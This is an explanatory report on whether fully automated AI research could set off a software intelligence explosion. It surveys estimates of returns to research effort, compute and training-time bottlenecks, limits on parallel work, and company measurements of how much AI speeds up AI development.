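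If that reply is right, slow adoption elsewhere makes it *more* likely that AI companies automate AI research before other employers automate most jobs. But the reply does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's point about experience. A laboratory could automate its own work completely and still have a system that had never dealt with a frightened patient or a hostile witness, and they would expect it to be poor at both until people let it practise.

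## How automated research could speed itself up

Once an AI company has automated its own research, better algorithms let it run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the same chips. These researchers then look for still better algorithms. But improvements tend to get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on which grows faster, the AI workforce or the difficulty of its work.

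The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. They count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's working day, because models produced about that many in attempts lasting up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. At that rate, the chips could run about 20 million automated researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers.

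This assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) warn in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to run a model of given ability halves about every six months. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction would take five years, though they expect much faster progress by the time AI can do all the research.

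Better software can enlarge the workforce in two ways. If a model takes less compute to run, the company can run proportionally more copies. If models take less compute to train, the company can train a more capable model on the same chips, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers that model would be worth. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the effective workforce grows in proportion to efficiency in both cases. They add that this could understate the gain from capability, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

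### When improvements get harder to find

Eth and Davidson illustrate the problem with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

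Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. If this pattern could continue forever, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

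Economists describe the same race with an equation based on a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it increases, and L is the size of the research workforce. The equation omits a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ describes how much having more researchers at the same time helps. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If λ is below 1, doubling the workforce has a smaller effect, because researchers partly duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a workforce of constant size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks.

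Dividing both sides by A gives the pace of progress, which is A's percentage growth rate: L^λ × A^(−β). If a fixed number of people do the research, the pace falls as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues note that this has been the normal pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research.

If research is fully automated and the supply of chips is fixed, the AI workforce grows in proportion to A, so we can replace L with A, and the pace of progress becomes A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. As A grows, progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant pace if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

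If λ is 1, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^(1−1/r). The table below applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Pace after each doubling, compared with before it | Pace after ten doublings, compared with the start | Time taken by ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
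| 0.8 | 0.84 times | 0.18 times | 12 years |
| 1.0 | The same | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 1.12 times | 3.2 times | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1.39 times | 27 times | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Fairly small differences in r therefore determine whether this improvement takes less than two years or more than a decade.

However, r determines only how the pace changes after automation, and the arrival of millions of AI researchers might also cause a large jump at the start. Eth and Davidson guess that it could shorten the doubling time from about six months to one or two. In this model, an r below 1 would rule out a lasting acceleration but not a short burst of very fast progress. If the first doubling took one month and r was only 0.7, efficiency would still double five times in about ten months before progress became much slower. *How quick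 and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published by Forethought like Eth and Davidson's report, therefore treats the initial speed-up and the returns to research as separate quantities.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson compared rates of improvement in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers in each. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition model to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. For language models, Epoch AI had estimated a halving about every eight months (95% confidence interval of five to 14 months). Eth and Davidson concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

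Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates but measured research effort by the number of published papers. They used Bayesian statistics to find which values of r best fitted the growth in papers and the estimated rate of software progress in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is large. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

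Paper counts are a crude measure of effort. For example, modern language models commonly use "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision research, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind these models. If the omitted research grew more slowly than the counted research, the true r is higher than the estimate. The data on progress are also poor. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate for each field, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

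Ho and Whitfill's separate estimates of λ and β are even less reliable. Their average λ across the three fields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. They call λ values above 1 unrealistic, but hope the ratio of the two exponents is more accurate than either alone.

Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute about two thirds of the weight, because it takes up roughly that share of research spending, so the combined research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Training efficiency improved about threefold a year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96. Changing the measure of effort therefore moves the estimate from comfortably above the threshold to just below it.

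Chan and colleagues add a reason to expect a lower r when the supply of chips is fixed. Software and computing power improved together in the period the estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only in large training runs. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, gives large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. The evidence makes an r above 1 quite plausible but doesn't establish it.

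### What the central estimates would mean

Chan and colleagues calculate how quickly progress would accelerate if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right. With an average λ of 1.40 and an average β of 1.01, each doubling of efficiency raises the pace by about 31%, because 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for improvements in training efficiency that come from software alone. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace would be more than ten times today's, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks.

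The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that the workforce grows in proportion to efficiency, and that no shortage of data or of chips for experiments slows the work. It also assumes that r stays constant while efficiency rises about 500-fold.

The unrealistic value of λ also affects the result. With the same r but a λ of 1, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months. If r were 1.2, at the bottom of Ho and Whitfill's central range, it would take about 37 months, and by then efficiency would have risen about a millionfold. It's far from clear that so much improvement is possible on the same chips. But the calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the millions of new researchers.

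Perhaps the least secure assumption is that the equation still holds in an intelligence explosion, which would multiply the number of researchers and their output many times over. Economists developed the equation for economies in which both grow by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it also implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that these researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries must come before others.

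### Research that is only partly automated

While people still do part of the research, their speed limits how much AI can speed up the whole project. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If people do a share h of the work and AI does the rest s times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(h + (1−h)/s) times as fast.

If AI can't shorten ten days of a 100-day project, it can't speed up the whole project more than tenfold. If it does the other 90 days' work ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, a speedup of only about fivefold.

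| Share of the work that stays human | Speed-up if AI does the rest ten times as fast | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| None | 10 times | No limit |

When AI is very fast, automating the last few tasks speeds up research the most. Automating the first half of the work can at most double the speed, but cutting the human share from 5% to 1% raises the maximum speedup from 20 times to 100 times. A laboratory could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest acceleration, then speed up sharply as AI took over the final tasks.

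Amdahl's law also limits the research feedback loop. If humans must always do a tenth of the work, better AI can make a laboratory at most ten times faster. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, the pace of progress eventually falls again. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the work people still do. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of research on both software and hardware produces an intelligence explosion despite such bottlenecks.

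The law treats the human share of the work as fixed, but a company can change it by reorganising the work. A laboratory that relies on an expert to choose the most promising of a hundred ideas could instead have AI test them all on a small scale and ask the expert to judge only the best results. This would shrink the human share, though it would use more chips. But people may also have to spend more time checking work as AI produces more of it.

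A similar limit applies to algorithms, because AI may be able to improve only some of them. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model. If AI eliminates almost all the compute used by one but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI makes the improvements that are easy for it, and slows down once those run out.

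In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found cheap improvements at first but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Returns to human contributors' work fell much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed cost an estimated $2,500. The test covered one optimisation problem, and the trend for the agents came from a single run, so it is modest evidence about research as a whole.

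### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the loop while automation is still incomplete. They ask whether AI progress has reached what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress even if staff, chips and other outside inputs don't grow.

Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 1% more efficient. Its models become slightly more capable, the better models make its research slightly more productive, and the extra research makes the algorithms more efficient again. Progress accelerates by itself if this final gain is larger than the original 1%. The size of the final gain depends on how much capability rises with efficiency, how much research productivity rises with capability, and how much efficiency rises with research (r in the equation above).

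For the last of these, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and chips used to improve it. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models trained with different amounts of compute, those trained with 1% more score about 0.065 points higher, and they assume that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Each 0.065-point gain must therefore make research at least 1% more productive, which works out to about 15% for a full ECI point (1% / 0.065 ≈ 15%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

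To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released it in February 2025 together with its coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 ≈ 4. A rate of 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain.

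The true figure is probably below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and even if the fourfold figure is correct, it overstates the effect on research, which depends on chips as well as labour. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the first few points may have added almost nothing and the latest ones far more than 9% each. Cunningham and colleagues similarly say that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

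The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If the returns to research were 1.9, as in Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8%, slightly below the 9% estimate. A higher estimate of algorithmic progress would also lower the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite one by Anson Ho in which the efficiency of the whole development process improves tenfold a year. However, research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

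The calibration therefore suggests that the loop was not strong enough to sustain itself with models up to Claude Opus 4.8. We can't confidently infer from it how much stronger AI would have to become. Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the paper, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### The shape of an explosion

Passing the threshold wouldn't mean that capabilities go to infinity. In the equation above, they do so on a definite date whenever r stays above 1. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, each trip round the feedback loop takes time, because AI has to design a change, test it and often train a new model before the improved system can start on the next change. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time. (He also uses the letter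 r for a different quantity, so his values are not comparable with the estimates above.)

If each round of improvement takes at least a month, no more than twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements give a finite result, however large each one is. Growth could still be faster than any exponential, with the growth rate itself rising from month to month, but capabilities could become infinite by a particular date only if the rounds kept getting shorter without limit.

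Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI had taken over making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI then thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But ever-shorter rounds of improvement don't always add up to a finite time. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and capabilities would stay finite at every date.

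Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He considers the following course of events plausible instead:

1. People do the research, and capabilities grow exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Capabilities grow exponentially again, but much faster than before.
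4. Improvements start to run out, and capabilities level off.

Nobody knows at what level the last phase would begin. Progress might stop because the laboratory has found the best algorithms its chips can run, because even the best possible neural network is far worse than some other kind of AI, or because the available data lacks knowledge that people rarely write down. It could also stop well before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process. Ord sees no good reason to assume that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to perfect intelligence, though people who discuss the subject sometimes do.

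He also points out that models in which A stands for efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since the laboratory only gains more researchers of the same ability. He considers these models something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

It would be hard to tell from measurements what kind of growth was under way. A measure of capability that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could follow this pattern forever and remain finite at every date, even though it might seem to be heading for infinity. Ord shows that, unless we already know the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to infinity. Cunningham and colleagues' calibration has the same limitation because it estimates the strength of the loop over one period, and that strength may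 change as bottlenecks appear or AI takes over more of the work.

The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still couldn't learn from experience or think of anything original.

Growth that stays finite can still be extremely fast. Ord notes that if AI made progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring ten years of progress at the human pace.

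## Whether chips and training time would hold research back

The calculations in the previous section mostly leave out the chips that AI researchers would need for experiments. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. A company with a thousand researchers already keeps its chips in use. If it had a million AI researchers and the same chips, they could propose a thousand times as many ideas but might achieve little more than the original thousand.

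*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) calls limited compute the best objection to a software-driven intelligence explosion. Automated researchers could waste fewer experiments than people do, but only up to a point. After that, the sceptic argues, progress with a fixed supply of chips would slow, because ideas keep getting harder to find and each new one takes more experiments. Automated research would then have to wait for the wider economy to supply more chips.

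### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For research labour L and experiment compute K, the amount of effective research is

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), so extra labour always helps, though less than proportionally.

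For complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit. With K = 1 and γ = 1/2, this leaves F = (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is 1, so unlimited researchers could at most double the pace of research. At 0.83, the exponent is 5, and the pace could rise at most 32-fold. The table gives the speed-up for different amounts of extra labour on the same chips.

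| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

According to Davidson, economists' estimates for other industries imply limits between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI had concluded that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency rose tenfold if the elasticity were around 0.7, a value it took from a study of US manufacturing.

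The limit also depends on the weight given to compute. If compute has two thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the limit at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of the elasticity for AI research. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each observation, they estimated the average wage, the rental price of the chips the company probably used, and the research compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the elasticity measures how strongly companies responded by using more of it per employee.

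Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and raw compute, which makes them strong substitutes. When they replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without proportionally more near-frontier experiments.

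The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company uses 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company has responded very strongly to the price, and the elasticity is 2. But suppose its largest training runs have also grown 1,000-fold, and each experiment is still a hundredth the size of the largest run. An experiment now costs 100 times as much relative to wages, and the company runs a tenth as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the company has cut back only modestly given the rise in cost, and the elasticity is 0.5.

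The two versions still disagreed when Whitfill and Wu dropped the years before 2020, left out 2024 (when AI might already have been helping with research) or used only DeepMind, which has the best wage data. However, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 means that labour and compute are complements, so even the more optimistic version doesn't firmly establish that labour can replace chips.

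The figures for research compute are the weakest part of the data. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

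Whether the research feedback loop can accelerate depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for compute. If the two are substitutes, progress can accelerate on fixed chips whenever r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition becomes (1−γ) × r > 1, where γ is the weight on compute. With a weight of two thirds, r would have to be above 3, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are below 2. If labour and compute are complements, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

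Davidson objects to that last condition because it treats the supply of experiments as fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better software therefore increases both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles the output whatever the elasticity, so an r above 1 is enough again. But the gain disappears if useful experiments need models that keep pace with the largest ones, because better algorithms make the largest models more capable too. The dispute about chips therefore depends largely on how much researchers can learn about large training runs from small experiments.

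### What small experiments reveal

Developers already rely on small experiments. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a much larger model will perform. Chan and colleagues note that some predictions work even from very small experiments and that more research could plausibly improve them.

The method has also failed. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan used such curves to recommend how to divide a growing compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, DeepMind researchers found that the recommendation used too little data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain that Kaplan's team had worked with small models and left some parameters out of the count. The two recommendations are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but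 DeepMind's is more efficient at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to it brought a 3.7-fold efficiency gain by 2023, assuming that developers had followed the earlier recommendation.

Gundlach and colleagues mainly asked where the progress in algorithms had come from. Earlier research had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, not the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

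The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. Extending the trend to the largest training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and the corrected recipe for data account for 88% of that gain. The compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so some of the progress that looked like a steady flow of new discoveries may have come from the growing benefit of these two older ones. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't see that benefit grow.

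These figures are extrapolated a very long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters. But the transformer's advantage was already growing with size among these tiny models, so a careful researcher with very little compute could have seen that it was likely to be the better choice for large ones. An AI workforce could look for other designs whose advantage grows in the same way. Nobody knows how many such designs exist, or how many look useless until the models are large.

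Companies' spending suggests that they value experiments highly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI based this split on reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train, counting trial runs as research. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

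Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a third of training compute, whereas Epoch AI's figures imply that it is nine times the compute used in final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training.

Both sides can use Epoch AI's split. A company that spends nine tenths of its research compute on things other than final runs evidently needs experiments. But that share, $4.5 billion, would pay for about 900 experiments, each using a hundredth of the compute of all the final runs combined, so automated researchers would have a large budget to spend better from the first day.

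### How researchers could get by with fewer chips

Davidson gives several reasons to think chips would limit AI research less than machinery limits a factory. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, and nobody has tested the formula over a factor of a million. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, because firms have time to reorganise. If a factory doubles its workers but not its machines, the workers get in one another's way at first, but managers eventually find better uses for them. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

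The usual estimates also concern adding more workers, while automated research would bring smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up, with no additional chips, if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was sixfold. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, stop failing ones early, speed up the code and improve models in ways that need little compute. A company could concentrate on whichever of these worked, so a shortage of chips would have to block all of them to stop progress.

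A commenter on Davidson's post makes a good point against very low elasticities. If the whole field were one slow researcher with today's chips, someone using the formula could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about four times as fast. The real field already outpaces that lone researcher by much more. The commenter also estimates that the compute available for experiments has grown about 100-million-fold in 13 years, and the number of people by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If compute and people were strong complements, compute should long ago have become so plentiful relative to people that adding more barely helped.

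This argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number hasn't grown nearly as much. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet progress in algorithms hasn't slowed. But the world total may be the wrong measure, because a leading company that raised its spending on experiments in step with its training runs could still run as many as before.

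Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He thinks the exact value within that range matters little until AI has multiplied research labour by about 100,000. Judging by the table above, it matters somewhat earlier, since 1,000 times the labour makes research 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other. He tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, and he describes the post as quickly written.

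Davidson's reasons make it hard to believe that AI research as a whole could speed up by no more than two or even six times. They are less convincing about how long an acceleration would last, because his survey and list of savings mostly concern a single jump in research quality.

### The time training takes

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for its training runs to finish. Chan and colleagues write that runs can currently take three months or more. If each generation of AI had to train the next from scratch, three-month runs would allow at most four generations a year.

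Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to stop lengthening at around nine months, which developers would reach by about 2027 on current trends. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains that there is a limit because a run that starts later, with better chips and algorithms, will overtake a very long one.

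The same reasoning implies that fast progress would make runs shorter. Suppose algorithms double in efficiency every month and each run keeps the algorithms it started with. A company that waits four months and then trains for five gets 5 × 16 = 80 months' worth of training at today's efficiency, compared with nine months' worth for a run that starts today and ends on the same date.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the loop. Its middle assumption is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles (an r of 1.25 in the previous section's formula). To double the pace of the whole cycle, a company also has to halve its training time, which it can do by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model faster. The pace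 then doubles after six efficiency doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company needs two.

That calculation assumes training runs shorten gradually as research speeds up. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while runs are still long and efficiency is already doubling every month. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in the model. In reality, they would reach some other limit first.

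| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore makes an explosion lasting a few weeks unlikely, but it does much less to prevent one lasting a year or two. The delay could be shorter than in the table, because a company can improve an existing model by making it cheaper to run, giving it better tools or training it further. The delay could also be much longer. Forethought assumes that halving the compute a run needs also halves the time it takes, which may not hold for very short runs because each step of training has to wait for the one before.

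### How many researchers can work at once

The equation in the previous section implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a model without that flaw. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second research team adds nothing new if it makes the same discovery as the first.

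Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good enough simulator would let them run many of the tests at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's work on coordinating teams of AI agents as one example. In his model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them all work in parallel.

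What happens after automation then depends on how fast that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual predictions hold.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

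An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion in Trammell's model but no longer sufficient. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. This could produce a large jump when research is automated. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

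He thinks automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and he presents the limit on parallel work as something to measure, though hardly any measurements exist yet. His argument weakens forecasts that rely on having many AI researchers, such as the millions that could run on OpenAI's chips. It applies less to gains from making each researcher more intelligent.

### Experiments that could settle the matter

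Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on past progress will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest also randomly varying the amount of labour, which would be expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI ones. An even cheaper option is for companies to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

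The trial would have to vary labour enormously. With ten times the labour and equal weights, research goes 2.8 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast at an elasticity of 1, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy results. With 1,000 times the labour, research goes 10 times as fast at the lower elasticity and 32 times as fast at the higher one. A company couldn't hire 1,000 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 1,000 times as many AI agents.

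Trammell proposes a similar trial to measure the limit on parallel work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small NanoGPT model faster, and the same amount of time. They could then see how large a group can get before its agents begin to duplicate one another's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Fixing the time separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as work goes on.

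A trial on small models wouldn't show whether its discoveries work on large ones, so Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to test algorithms at increasingly large scales. If the algorithms' ranking at small scale usually predicts their ranking at large scale, AI researchers could make a lot of progress on the chips they already have. If it usually doesn't, they would need more chips as models grew. The most informative test would be at the scale of the largest training runs, but very few organisations have enough chips to run it.

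## What has been measured inside AI companies

Until someone runs those trials, the main evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from AI companies' everyday work. The most thorough study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was the main reason. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted it.

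Published estimates of the speed-up range from less than twofold to twelvefold, largely because people measure different things. Some count the code each engineer produces. Others estimate how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. METR estimates how much faster the models improve. At a single company, engineers could produce eight times as much code and researchers could work 2.5 times as fast, while the models improve only 1.5 times as fast.

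### What the companies report

The most detailed company figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, and more than 80% by May 2026. The amount of code each engineer merged hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

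Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. AI does unusually well at such tasks because people have already chosen the goal and a computer can score every attempt.

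To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, investigating an open-ended problem with Claude, had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of Anthropic's best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. These results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than the researchers', because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done badly.

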